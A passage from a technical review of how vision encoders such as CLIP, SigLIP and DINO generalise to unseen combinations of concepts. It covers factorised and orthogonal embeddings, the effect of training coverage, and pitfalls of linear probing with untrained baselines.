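With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on the combinations they had trained on. On held-out combinations, accuracy at naming the coloured digits fell by around 78%, to below the chance level of one in three. This may be because each colour appears with only two of the three digits in training, so a network can learn that the colour rules out the third digit, which is the right answer in the test. Accuracy fell by only 3% for orientation in FSprites and by 17% for object colour in 3D Shapes.

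Adding images of the same combinations did not solve the problem. Uselis and colleagues raised the number of training images from 7,500 to 30,000, and to as many as 120,000 for dSprites and FSprites, but accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% on held-out combinations. However, this experiment used k = 1. If each colour appears with only one shape, the network can identify both from the colour alone, and more images of the same combinations cannot correct this. More images also did not help in a follow-up with MPI3D photographs, which is more convincing because it used k = 2.

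Adding combinations helped, and the effect is clearest where the number of images stayed the same. The table gives accuracy (%) on held-out combinations for the ResNet and a vision transformer, both trained from scratch.

| Dataset | Combinations per value | Training images | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 60,000 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| Coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 60,000 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
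| FSprites | 13 of 14 | 60,000 | 80.1 | 66.0 |
| FSprites | 13 of 14 | 120,000 | – | 57.3 |

On the coloured digits, doubling the number of combinations while halving the images in each raised the ResNet's accuracy by 29 points and the transformer's by 23.5. With the architecture, labels and total number of images fixed, the choice of combinations determined whether the network generalised well. Architecture still mattered on FSprites, where the ResNet did much better than the transformer, and doubling the number of images did not help the transformer.

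The number of values per concept, n, affected accuracy independently of the share of combinations seen. Accuracy rose with n when the researchers held out only one combination per value, but this also raises the share seen, from 67% at n = 3 to 90% at n = 10. Accuracy also rose with n when they fixed k, the number of combinations seen per value, which lowers the share. A network that sees 2 of 10 shapes in each colour can therefore do better than one that sees 2 of 4.

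### When the embeddings begin to factorise

Uselis and colleagues then examined the embeddings of these networks, using images of all the combinations. They describe three phases, with approximate boundaries that differ slightly between passages of the paper:

- Below about 10% of combinations, even a linear probe trained on every combination read the concepts with less than 80% accuracy. The network's own classifiers were at chance on held-out combinations.
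- Between about 25% and 75%, such a probe reached 100%, and the network's classifiers reached 60% to 80% on held-out combinations.
- Above about 75%, R² exceeded 0.8, the vectors for the two concepts were nearly at right angles, and accuracy on held-out combinations passed 90% for most datasets.

The middle phase corresponds to the second encoder in the example, from which a classifier can read both concepts, but not reliably in combinations it has not seen.

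Factorisation and generalisation rose together as coverage grew, but this does not prove that one caused the other. The labels probably contributed as well, because every training image had a label for each concept and a linear classifier had to predict each label from the same embedding. Training therefore favoured embeddings that kept both concepts linearly readable. Hermann and Lampinen's networks, which had labels for only one concept, became worse at representing the others. Broad coverage might help less when a network is trained without labels for both concepts.

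### Why two combinations per value can be enough

Uselis and colleagues prove that if an encoder already factorises perfectly, k = 2 is enough for a linear classifier to identify both concepts in all n(n − 2) unseen combinations. With 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, the classifier needs only 120 of the 3,600 combinations for training.

The proof has three steps:

1. Average the embeddings of all training images. Because every value appears equally often, this average equals the average over the full grid. Subtract it from each embedding.
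2. Average the results for each of the 2n training combinations. Each average is the sum of one unknown colour vector and one unknown shape vector, which gives 2n equations for 2n unknown vectors. Solve them.
3. Add the vectors to predict the embedding of any unseen combination, and build a classifier that responds to the colour part and ignores the shape part, or the reverse.

In the four-by-four grid above, for example, colour 1 with shape 3 must lie at

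(colour 1, shape 2) + (colour 2, shape 3) − (colour 2, shape 2)

and all three of these are training combinations. Repeating the step predicts the rest of the grid. With k = 1 this is impossible, because no two training combinations share a colour or a shape.

The paper describes the 2n equations as independent, but one of them follows from the others, because adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape leaves all the sums unchanged. The solution is unique only because the colour vectors and the shape vectors must each sum to zero after the subtraction in the first step. The paper proves this separately, so the conclusion holds.

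The assumptions are strict. Factorisation must be exact, even for combinations absent from the readout's training data, and unlabelled properties must vary evenly. The vectors for the two concepts must also span 2n − 1 dimensions, so that no colour's vector is a mixture of the vectors for other colours and shapes. Real encoders can violate the last condition. For example, if sizes lie along a single line in the embedding, the vector for a medium object is exactly a mixture of the vectors for a small one and a large one.

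The proof also concerns only the readout. It shows that factorisation is sufficient for this kind of generalisation, not that training an encoder on two combinations per value will make it factorise. The networks trained from scratch on so few combinations did not generalise well. In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues argue that factorisation is also necessary, and they report partial factorisation in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO.

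### Testing pretrained encoders

The proof suggests a test for pretrained encoders, in which one estimates the concept vectors from two combinations per value and uses them to classify images of the remaining combinations. If the embeddings met the proof's assumptions, accuracy would be perfect. Uselis and colleagues ran this test on a supervised ImageNet ResNet-50, a DINO ResNet-50, and the large transformers of DINOv2 and CLIP.

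All four encoders did better than chance, but none was perfect, and the results varied greatly between concepts. All four exceeded 90% for the background in PUG-Animal. CLIP did best on the colour of the digits and of the objects in 3D Shapes, while DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation. On the MPI3D photographs, every encoder was almost perfect on colour and worse on shape. A low score could mean that the embeddings do not factorise, or that a concept such as size occupies too few dimensions for the method to separate its values.

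The researchers also trained ordinary probes on the frozen embeddings and increased the share of combinations used for training. The table gives accuracy (%) on held-out combinations in FSprites, first for a linear probe and then for a small non-linear network.

| Encoder | 25% seen | 50% seen | 75% seen | 93% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 59 / 55 | 67 / 65 | 75 / 75 | 79 / 82 |
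| ResNet-50, DINO | 60 / 67 | 71 / 80 | 76 / 88 | 80 / 92 |
| ViT-L, DINOv2 | 68 / 70 | 78 / 83 | 84 / 91 | 86 / 95 |
| ViT-L, CLIP | 61 / 64 | 70 / 74 | 75 / 79 | 76 / 84 |

Coverage also mattered when the encoders were frozen. Uselis and colleagues report that every pretrained encoder, with its best probe, outperformed the ResNet trained from scratch. On FSprites, the size of the advantage depends on the probe. The from-scratch ResNet reached 80.1% after training on 93% of the combinations, about the same as linear probes on the two pretrained ResNets. With non-linear probes, the ResNet pretrained on ImageNet labels did slightly better than the from-scratch one, and the ResNet pretrained with DINO did much better. The two pretrained ResNets share an architecture and a source of images, so the training objective probably explains much of the difference between them.

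### Coverage in other networks

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, also found that coverage matters, though not for every pair of properties. They trained diffusion models, which generate images, on simple drawings with specified properties. For colour and shape, showing more combinations while keeping the total number of images fixed improved the drawings of held-out combinations, while adding images of the same combinations gave no consistent improvement. Accuracy was near 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, and 100% with six or more colours. But for shape and number of objects, shape accuracy stayed between 10% and 14% whether the models had seen 25% or 75% of the combinations.

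Which combinations are missing from training also matters. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 5,000 training runs with many architectures. The experiments kept the number of images and combinations fixed and varied how many concept values each test combination shared with its closest training example. In most cases, accuracy rose with the number of shared values. For example, a small blue cube would be easier to recognise after training on small blue balls, which share two values with it, than after training only on objects that share one. Uselis and colleagues could not have seen this effect because they used only two concepts, so the closest training example always shared exactly one value.

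*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why it is difficult to design an encoder whose architecture makes up for combinations missing from training. The constraint that such an encoder needs depends on the arrangement of all possible images, including those of unseen combinations, so designers cannot easily build it in. In the paper's experiments on photorealistic rendered images, encoders trained from scratch generally did poorly on held-out combinations and needed larger-scale pretraining to improve. Scale can evidently help when the additional images are varied, as they are in pretraining.

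### Combinations in CLIP's training data

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* controlled which object classes appeared in which image styles in CLIP's training data. It then tested the models on sketches of classes that had appeared in training only in other styles.

| Training images | Accuracy on held-out sketches |
|---|---|
| Natural images | 19.5% |
| Natural images and sketches of some other classes | 19.2% |
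| Natural images and several other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| All styles, with sketches of some other classes | 28.1% |
| All styles, with sketches only of classes that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, with sketches of the tested classes too | 44.3% |

The benefit of more varied styles agrees with the results of Uselis and colleagues. But adding sketches of only some of the possible classes slightly reduced accuracy, perhaps because the model learned that a sketch always shows one of those classes. This resembles the case where colours ruled out the correct digit. Crude line drawings from the game Quick, Draw! were an extreme case, with 50.7% accuracy for classes that CLIP had seen in this style and 1.7% for the others.

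Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, studied CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million images with captions. For each pair of words they calculated

PMI = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

which is high if the words appear in the same caption more often than their separate frequencies predict. They then generated images that paired an ImageNet object with a second object. CLIP named the ImageNet object 14 percentage points more accurately for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. A much larger model narrowed the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. Qu and Xie did not change the pretraining data, however, so unusual pairs may also have been harder for other reasons.

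Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They tested CLIP on photographs and captions whose full set of objects had never appeared together in its pretraining data. CLIP matched these images and captions almost as well as those with familiar combinations, and the frequency of the individual objects in the pretraining data predicted its success.

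Differences between the two tasks make the results easier to reconcile. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a match as correct if it was among the model's top ten, which may require only a rough record of the objects present. They also counted a set of three objects as new even if CLIP had seen every pair within it. They did not test combinations of properties within one object, such as the size and colour of a shape, where Uselis and colleagues found that coverage mattered so much.

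## Additive and orthogonal concept directions in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

In 2025, Uselis and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can succeed on held-out combinations of concepts if an encoder's embeddings factorise. Their 2026 paper proves that, under certain conditions, the embeddings must factorise for linear classifiers to succeed, and changes in different concepts must move the embeddings in perpendicular directions. It also measures how closely the embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO fit this structure, with an untrained transformer as the baseline.

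### Three requirements for generalisation

The theory concerns a frozen encoder with one linear probe per concept, trained on some of the combinations and used on all of them. It sets three requirements:

- Divisibility: there are linear probes that read every concept correctly in every combination.
- Transferability: probes trained on only some combinations are also correct on the rest.
- Stability: probes trained on different sets of combinations give the same probabilities for any embedding.

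The last two apply only to certain kinds of training set. For k concepts with two values each, the training set can be any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. Six concepts have 64 combinations, so a training set needs 33 arbitrary combinations or 7 chosen the second way.

If an encoder meets all three requirements, each embedding is a sum of one vector per concept value, and

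(u<sub>blue</sub> − u<sub>red</sub>) · (u<sub>square</sub> − u<sub>circle</sub>) = 0

The step from red to blue is therefore perpendicular to the step from circle to square. Red and blue belong to the same concept, so the theorem does not restrict the angle between their vectors.

An invented encoder shows why factorisation is not enough by itself:

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
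| Blue | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |

The step from red to blue is (1, 0) for both shapes, and the step from circle to square is (1, 1) for both colours, so the embeddings factorise perfectly, but the two steps meet at 45 degrees. Suppose a colour probe is trained on three of the four combinations. With enough training, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. If the blue square is missing, the boundary is x − y = 0.5, and the probe classifies the blue square correctly. If the red square is missing, the boundary is x = 0.5, and the probe misclassifies the red square as blue.

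If the squares were at (0, 1) and (1, 1) instead, the steps would be perpendicular, and the boundary would be x = 0.5 no matter which combination was missing. The 2025 proof does not require right angles because it constructs a suitable classifier from the concept vectors, but ordinary training may not find such a classifier.

### The proof through maximum-margin classifiers

For colour and shape, the argument runs as follows:

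1. Train a colour probe on a red circle, a blue circle and a red square. The blue circle is the only blue example, so it must lie exactly on the edge of the margin. With the usual scaling, its score is +1.
2. Every combination is the only example of its colour in some other training set. Stability means that all these sets produce the same probe. Every blue object must therefore score exactly +1 and every red object exactly −1, whatever its shape.
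3. A maximum-margin boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes, where each class includes the points between its examples. By comparing training sets and using the exact scores of the shape probe, Uselis and colleagues show that this line must join two objects of the same shape. Since there is only one colour probe, the line has the same direction and length for circles and squares. The step from red to blue is therefore constant, and the embeddings factorise.
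4. The step from red to blue is perpendicular to the colour boundary. The step from circle to square does not change the colour score, so it runs parallel to that boundary. The two steps are at right angles.

The converse also holds for two-valued concepts. If embeddings factorise and the steps are perpendicular, every permitted training set gives the same correct probes. This is because any training set with more than half of the combinations contains, for each concept, a pair that differs only in that concept, and one such pair is enough to determine that concept's boundary.

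### What the theorem assumes

The additive structure depends mostly on stability. Uselis and colleagues construct embeddings without stability from which linear probes recover both concepts perfectly, even though the additive score R² is as low as 0.32. This is possible because the points can move considerably and still stay on the correct side of each probe's boundary.

The stability requirement is also very strict. Two probes trained on different examples could both classify every held-out combination correctly but differ slightly in confidence. This would violate stability, and the theorem would no longer apply. Uselis and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that there is "essentially no choice" about the geometry, but this is true only when stability is exact. They leave approximate stability to future work.

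The proof also covers only concepts with two values, but some concepts in the datasets have more, up to 68. For these, Uselis and colleagues test the natural extension, in which every change in one concept's value is perpendicular to every change in another's.

The theorem applies to any encoder that meets its requirements, including one with random weights, so measurements are needed to tell whether the geometry comes from pretraining or architecture.

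### Recovering the concept vectors

Uselis and colleagues used three datasets, with one image for each combination:

| Dataset | Concepts | Values, all concepts together | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal | 4 | 138 | 39,168 |
| dSprites | 6 | 49 | 180,000 |
| MPI3D photographs | 7 | 40 | 64,800 |

The vector for "red" is the average embedding of all red images minus the average embedding of all images. Red appears equally often with every value of the other concepts, so their contributions cancel. In the four-embedding example, the overall average is (1, 0.5), the vector for red is (−0.5, 0), and the vector for square is (0.5, 0.5). Adding these two vectors to the overall average gives (1, 1), the embedding of the red square.

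The method comes from *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023), which approximates the embeddings of vision-language models as combinations of a smaller set of vectors. The paper calls these vectors "ideal words" because they express concepts directly in the embedding space and need not match the embedding of any actual word.

### Projecting and whitening before computing R²

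R² is the share of the variation in the embeddings that the sums of concept vectors explain. Uselis and colleagues changed the embeddings in two ways before calculating R².

First, they trained a linear probe for every concept and projected the embeddings onto the probes' directions. A pretrained encoder also represents things the dataset doesn't label, such as the texture of a background wall. Without the projection, this extra information would count as a failure to factorise. PUG-Animal has at most 138 probe directions, so the projection discards most of the 768 dimensions of a model such as CLIP ViT-L/14.

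Second, they whitened the projected embeddings by rescaling them to have the same variance in every direction. Otherwise, a concept that causes large changes could keep R² high even when another concept is missing from the embedding. In one of the paper's artificial examples, a two-dimensional embedding contains no information about one of the two concepts but still has an R² of 0.991. Whitening lowers the score to 0.564. An embedding that factorises perfectly scores 1 with or without whitening.

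After whitening, R² is the average of the scores for the separate directions. A value near 0.5 can therefore mean that the concept vectors explain half the variation in every direction, or that they explain nearly all of it in some directions and very little in others.

The projection makes R² depend partly on how well the probes work, which complicates the comparison with an untrained network. If a probe fails to detect a concept, its weights may point in a direction that has little to do with that concept, lowering R².

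### R² in pretrained and untrained encoders

The baseline was OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 with random weights. Depending on the dataset, it scored between 0.12 and 0.42, and the pretrained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Every pretrained encoder scored above the baseline on every dataset, although the two ranges overlap slightly.

The untrained network's score is far from zero. Concept vectors fitted to pure noise would explain almost nothing here, because at most 138 vectors would have to account for tens of thousands of embeddings. Some additive structure must therefore exist without training. Random layers tend to preserve similarities between their inputs, and the images already have such similarities. For example, two drawings with the same shape in nearly the same place share many pixels. Uselis and colleagues did not calculate R² for raw pixels, so it is unclear how much of the untrained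 score comes from the transformer and how much from the images.

Pretraining adds to this structure but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Uselis and colleagues looked for a pattern in what remained after they subtracted the concept vectors in CLIP and SigLIP 2. They found the remainder spread over many directions, with none dominant, and concluded that it was unstructured. However, whitening makes this result almost inevitable. It gives every direction a variance of 1, so with an R² of about 0.5, the remaining variance averages about 0.5 per direction and cannot exceed 1 in any direction. The remainder could still contain information about particular combinations, such as a blue square, spread over many directions.

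Image quality also seems to affect how well embeddings fit the sums. In SigLIP 2 examples from PUG-Animal, the best-fitting embeddings generally came from clean scenes in which the animal, its size and its texture were easy to make out.

### Angles between concept directions

Uselis and colleagues tested whether the concept vectors were perpendicular by computing the absolute cosine between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel or opposite ones. They first centred each concept's vectors by subtracting their average. They did not project the embeddings for this test, so the results do not depend on the quality of the probes.

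Directions for different concepts had an average similarity of 0.09 to 0.12 in the pretrained encoders (angles of roughly 83 to 85 degrees) and 0.32 in the untrained one (roughly 71 degrees). Within a concept, the average was 0.53 to 0.55 in the pretrained encoders. The untrained encoder's directions were also more similar within concepts than across them, so it showed a weaker form of the predicted pattern.

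Part of this pattern, though, follows from centring, which makes each concept's vectors sum to zero. If a concept has only two values, like object size in MPI3D, the two vectors are exact opposites and their similarity is 1 in any encoder. For three vectors of equal length, it is 0.5. Greater similarity within concepts than across them is therefore weak evidence that either architecture or training has an effect. Similarity across concepts is more informative, and pretraining changed it substantially.

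The pattern in the untrained encoder also disappeared in some tests. In the paper's appendix, Uselis and colleagues used the models' text encoders as probes, with descriptions such as "a picture of a small object". On PUG-Animal, the untrained model's similarity was about 0.5 both within and across concepts. On ImageNet-AO, a set of images labelled with an adjective and a noun, it was 0.49 both within and across concepts. In CLIP ViT-L/14, similarity was 0.10 among nouns, 0.14 among adjectives and 0.07 between nouns and adjectives.

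The untrained model's values are probably high because its embeddings vary mostly along a few shared directions. A larger object and a lighter background might then shift the embedding in much the same way. Pretraining seems to spread the concepts over more directions. This alone would bring them closer to right angles, because two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. The concept directions in the pretrained encoders are close to perpendicular, but they still overlap more than random directions would.

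### How many dimensions a concept takes up

Under the theory, divisibility also requires the embedding to have at least one dimension per concept, however many values each concept has. For example, two dimensions are too few for three two-valued concepts, because the concepts have eight combinations and three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions.

A concept with many values can therefore lie along a single line, and some concepts in pretrained encoders come close to this. In OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, one direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the six sizes in dSprites, and four directions were enough for the ten vertical positions in MPI3D. Concepts without a natural order, such as the kind of animal, generally needed more directions.

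These low counts support one explanation for the pretrained encoders' uneven results in the 2025 test, which is that a concept such as size can occupy too few dimensions for the test's method even when the embedding is additive.

### Factorisation and accuracy on held-out combinations

Uselis and colleagues also checked whether encoders that factorise better generalise better. They trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations in each dataset, tested them on another 10%, and averaged the accuracy over the concepts. On all three datasets, encoders with a higher R² were more accurate. The untrained transformer had a low R² and low accuracy.

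The relationship held for training sets containing 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, with three random seeds for each size. It flattened when most encoders were close to perfect, especially on dSprites and MPI3D. It also held in the text-encoder tests, for which Uselis and colleagues trained no probes.

The held-out combinations in these datasets are easier than those in the 2025 experiments, which removed pairs such as "blue" and "square" from training altogether. In dSprites, the tenth of the images used for training contains 18,000 images, and there are only 30 pairs of colour and shape. If those images are selected at random, the probe sees about 600 examples of each pair, and a test image is new only in its full combination of six values. PUG-Animal is a harder test because each pair of animal and background appears in only nine images. With a random tenth for training, about 43% of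 the test images would show a pair the probe had never seen.

R² and accuracy also depend on the same probes, so an encoder whose probes work badly may score low on both. The encoders differ in size, from about 22 million parameters to 3.6 billion, and in their training data. The untrained baseline shows that a large network with a 768-dimensional embedding can still score low, and Uselis and colleagues argue that this rules out dimensionality and scale as explanations. But among the pretrained encoders, larger models or more varied data could improve both factorisation and accuracy without one causing the other.

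### One untrained architecture

The comparison is closest for the pretrained CLIP and OpenCLIP models that share the baseline's ViT-L/14 architecture, so their difference from the baseline comes from pretraining. A small DINO transformer, or a SigLIP model with a different patch size and embedding size, also differs from the baseline in architecture. All the encoders are transformers, so the results don't cover convolutional networks, which have more spatial structure built in and might score higher without training.

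The appendix adds datasets and training-set sizes but no second untrained architecture. The error bars for the angles show variation between pairs of concepts, not between networks with different random weights. The paper mentions three seeds for the experiment on training-set size but does not specify whether the untrained encoder received new weights each time. The gap in similarity across concepts, 0.32 against about 0.1, is probably too large to be explained by chance variation in the random weights, but this is less certain for the smaller gaps in R².

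### Contrastive and self-supervised pretraining

Uselis and colleagues found similar R² scores across the models, and the link between R² and accuracy held for DINO, which was trained without captions, as well as for CLIP and SigLIP. Embeddings can therefore be partly additive without language training. In PUG-Animal, CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 needed almost the same number of directions for each concept, though all four were trained to match images with text.

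The study included no encoder pretrained on class labels. The 2025 test included a supervised ResNet-50 but did not measure the geometry separately. Little work has tested whether supervised pretraining produces the same additive and nearly perpendicular directions.

To isolate the effect of labels, Uselis and colleagues also ran an experiment without an encoder or images. They gave each combination its own random vector and trained these vectors together with linear probes to classify every concept. R² was at least 0.7 in most settings. Directions for different concepts were less similar than directions within a concept, and became closer to orthogonal as the number of concepts grew.

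The experiment used no image data or visual architecture, so neither can explain this result. Labels for every concept and a linear classifier were enough to produce much of the structure. This is consistent with the additive embeddings of the networks trained from scratch with broad coverage in 2025. But the experiment trained on all the combinations, or on a sample of 100,000 when there were more, so it did not test generalisation. It also provided a label for every concept, which the usual pretraining methods do not.

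## When an untrained network passes a linear probe

The untrained transformer that Uselis and colleagues used as a baseline had some additive structure. Untrained networks can also do well on an ordinary linear probe, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits. High probe accuracy on a pretrained encoder is therefore weak evidence of learning unless an untrained network does clearly worse. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why untrained networks can succeed, proposes three further tests, and applies them to pretrained and untrained versions of the same encoders.

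### Control tasks

The first well-known warning about probes came from research on language. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that because a probe is trained, it may learn the task without help from how the representation is organised. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a pretrained language network. For comparison, they used a control task that assigned each distinct word a random label, fixed across all its occurrences. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

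Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0).

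*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but criticises the use of control labels. Each word has the same control label in every sentence, whereas "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, so a probe does best on the control task by memorising each word's label. Researchers still adapt the method to new settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the same random label to all of a language model's internal states at one position in its reasoning, to check that a probe detects more than the position.

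In vision, testing on held-out combinations prevents a probe from passing through similar memorisation, because a probe that has memorised a label for each training combination has no label for a new combination. Neither method rules out that the encoder's random layers have made the concept easy to read.

### Why random features can be enough

In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht turned each input x into many features √2 cos(ω · x + b), with random ω and b. Together these features approximate a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, so a linear regression on them can replace a slower non-linear method. On census data, 500 random features gave an error of 5%, compared with 9% for a standard kernel method.

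Kutluozen and colleagues use this theory to show when a linear readout can recover concepts from random features. Let ψ<sub>ω</sub>(x) be the value of a random feature with weights ω. The main assumption is that each concept z<sub>j</sub> is a weighted average over all possible features:

z<sub>j</sub>(x) = E<sub>ω</sub>[β<sub>j</sub>(ω) ψ<sub>ω</sub>(x)]

The features must be independent random draws with absolute values of at most K, and the average of β<sub>j</sub>² must be at most R². For k concepts, suppose the number of features d satisfies

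d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, some linear readout recovers the concepts with a total mean squared error of at most ε.

The proof weights each of the d features by its β<sub>j</sub>(ω) and averages the results. This sample average has true mean z<sub>j</sub>(x), so its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. Summing over the k concepts gives a bound of kK²R²/d. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the total squared error exceeds ε is at most kK²R²/(dε).

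For 12 concepts with K² = 2, R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 4,800 features. With R = 10, it requires 480,000. R is small for concepts that vary smoothly with the input, as the kernel measures smoothness, but it can be very large for others. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) proves that a broad class of random features cannot approximate some single neurons unless the number of features or the size of the readout weights grows exponentially with the input dimension.

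The theorem also guarantees only that a good readout exists, not that a probe fitted on a limited number of images will find it. The units of a deep network share their earlier layers, so they are not fully independent. Only an experiment can show whether an embedding of several hundred numbers is rich enough.

A linear probe can identify object classes from an untrained network's features, but much less accurately than from a pretrained network's. *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022) fitted a linear classifier to 4,096 features from untrained ResNet-18 networks and reached 10.3% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Raw pixels gave 3.4%, although there were 37 times as many. The random layers clearly helped, but a probe on the last block of Alain and Bengio's pretrained ResNet-50 reached 69%.

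### Forward and reverse R²

Forward R² measures how well a linear probe predicts the concepts from the embedding. It can be high when the concepts account for most of the embedding's variation, which Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model. It can also be high when most of the variation has no linear relation to the concepts.

Reverse R² distinguishes the two by predicting the embedding from the concepts:

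R²<sub>rev</sub> = 1 − Σ‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / Σ‖f(x) − m‖²

Here f(x) is the embedding, z(x) lists the concept values, m is the average embedding, and W and μ come from the best linear fit. The idea comes from comparisons between networks and brains. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), for example, predicts neurons from network units and vice versa.

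Suppose an object can be in three positions and an encoder gives an embedding of two numbers:

| Position z | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second number | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A probe can read the position directly from the first number, so forward R² is 1. For reverse R², the position predicts the first number perfectly. The best linear prediction of the second is its average, 4, because it is equally high at both ends. The squared errors are 4, 16 and 4, which add up to 24. The total variation is 2 for the first number plus 24 for the second, so

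R²<sub>rev</sub> = 1 − 24/26 ≈ 0.08

The second number still depends on position, but not linearly. An encoder may represent a concept along a curve, so a low reverse R² does not show that the concept is missing.

Reverse R² also has a ceiling. If the concept values vary in r independent dimensions, a linear prediction from them can vary in at most r directions of the embedding. It cannot explain more than the variance in the r directions where the embedding varies most, its leading principal components. With λ<sub>i</sub> for the variance along each component, in descending order, the ceiling is

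C<sub>r</sub> = (λ₁ + … + λ<sub>r</sub>) / (λ₁ + … + λ<sub>d</sub>)

In the example, r is 1 and the leading component is the second number, so the ceiling is 24/26, or 0.92. The embedding reaches about 8% of that ceiling.

A second test, spectral concentration, keeps only the r leading components, rescales them to equal variance and calculates the average share of their variance that a linear function of the concepts explains. The example scores 0 because its leading component has no linear relation to position. The third test, transfer between visual styles, checks whether a probe fitted on images in one style works on images of the same scenes in another.

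### Weight decay in a simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on points in a square, using each point's two coordinates as the concepts. They turned each point into 256 random cosine features and passed these through a small non-linear network. They left some networks untrained and trained others to output the coordinates through a linear readout, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The table shows results for networks with 1,024 features. The last column gives results for a probe fitted on points near the centre and tested on points further out.

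| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | R² further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.89 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Trained, weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Untrained networks reached a forward R² of almost 1 with only about 100 features, so the probe could not distinguish them from trained ones. Reverse R² distinguished trained from untrained networks, and it also separated the two trained networks, which did equally well with the probe.

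Kutluozen and colleagues expected weight decay to have this effect. If a coordinate changes the embedding by only 0.1, the readout needs a weight of 10 to recover it. Weight decay penalizes such large weights, so training puts the coordinates in directions with more variance. The result fits this explanation, although the penalty applied to every weight in the network, not just the readout's.

The other measures were less reliable here. Spectral concentration in the untrained network rose from 0.16 with four features to 0.71 with 1,024, not far from the trained networks' values of almost 1. Dividing reverse R² by its ceiling can also mislead. The untrained network's two leading components held only about 25% of the variance, so a reverse R² of 0.2 was about 80% of the ceiling, and the ratio would hide most of the difference between this network and a trained one. Kutluozen and colleagues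 recommend reporting the ratio alongside reverse R², not instead of it.

### Object positions in SVG-World

To test real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues made SVG-World, a set of drawings with four people and two animals. A program draws the same layouts in two styles, underwater and Western, with 10,000 images in each. The probes had to recover 12 concepts: the horizontal position and depth of each figure.

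Probes on the class token of DINOv3-B/16, a mid-sized version of DINOv3, reached an average forward R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Part of this gap came from the probe's ridge penalty, which penalises large readout weights. The untrained embeddings varied so little that reading them required large weights. Tuning the penalty for each encoder raised the untrained network's score to 0.66 and the pretrained one's to 0.91.

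The remaining gap was mostly on the animals, which are small. With the fixed penalty, the pretrained encoder scored 0.89 for people and 0.87 for animals, while the untrained one scored 0.41 and 0.17. An earlier set of drawings with a single face gave similar results. Linear probes predicted the position and size of the face from both encoders with R² above 0.85, but for the eyes and mouth, the untrained encoder scored at most 0.23 and the pretrained one between 0.67 and 0.99. An untrained transformer probably mixes information from all the patches fairly evenly, so a detail that covers only a few patches has little effect on the embedding.

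The relative gap was larger for reverse R², which was 0.18 for the pretrained encoder and 0.02 for the untrained one. In the underwater style, these values were 35% and 5% of their respective ceilings. The pretrained encoder needed 17 principal components to capture 90% of the variance that the positions could predict, while five untrained versions needed 55 to 59.

For the style test, the researchers averaged the patch tokens and measured the correlation between predicted and true positions. When they applied the probe to the other style, the correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.65 with the pretrained encoder and from 0.51 to 0.23 with the untrained one. For animals, the correlation was still about 0.76 with the pretrained encoder but near zero with the untrained one. However, the transferred probes got the scale of the positions badly wrong. Even after the researchers corrected the scale using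 images in the new style, R² for the pretrained encoder's class token was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

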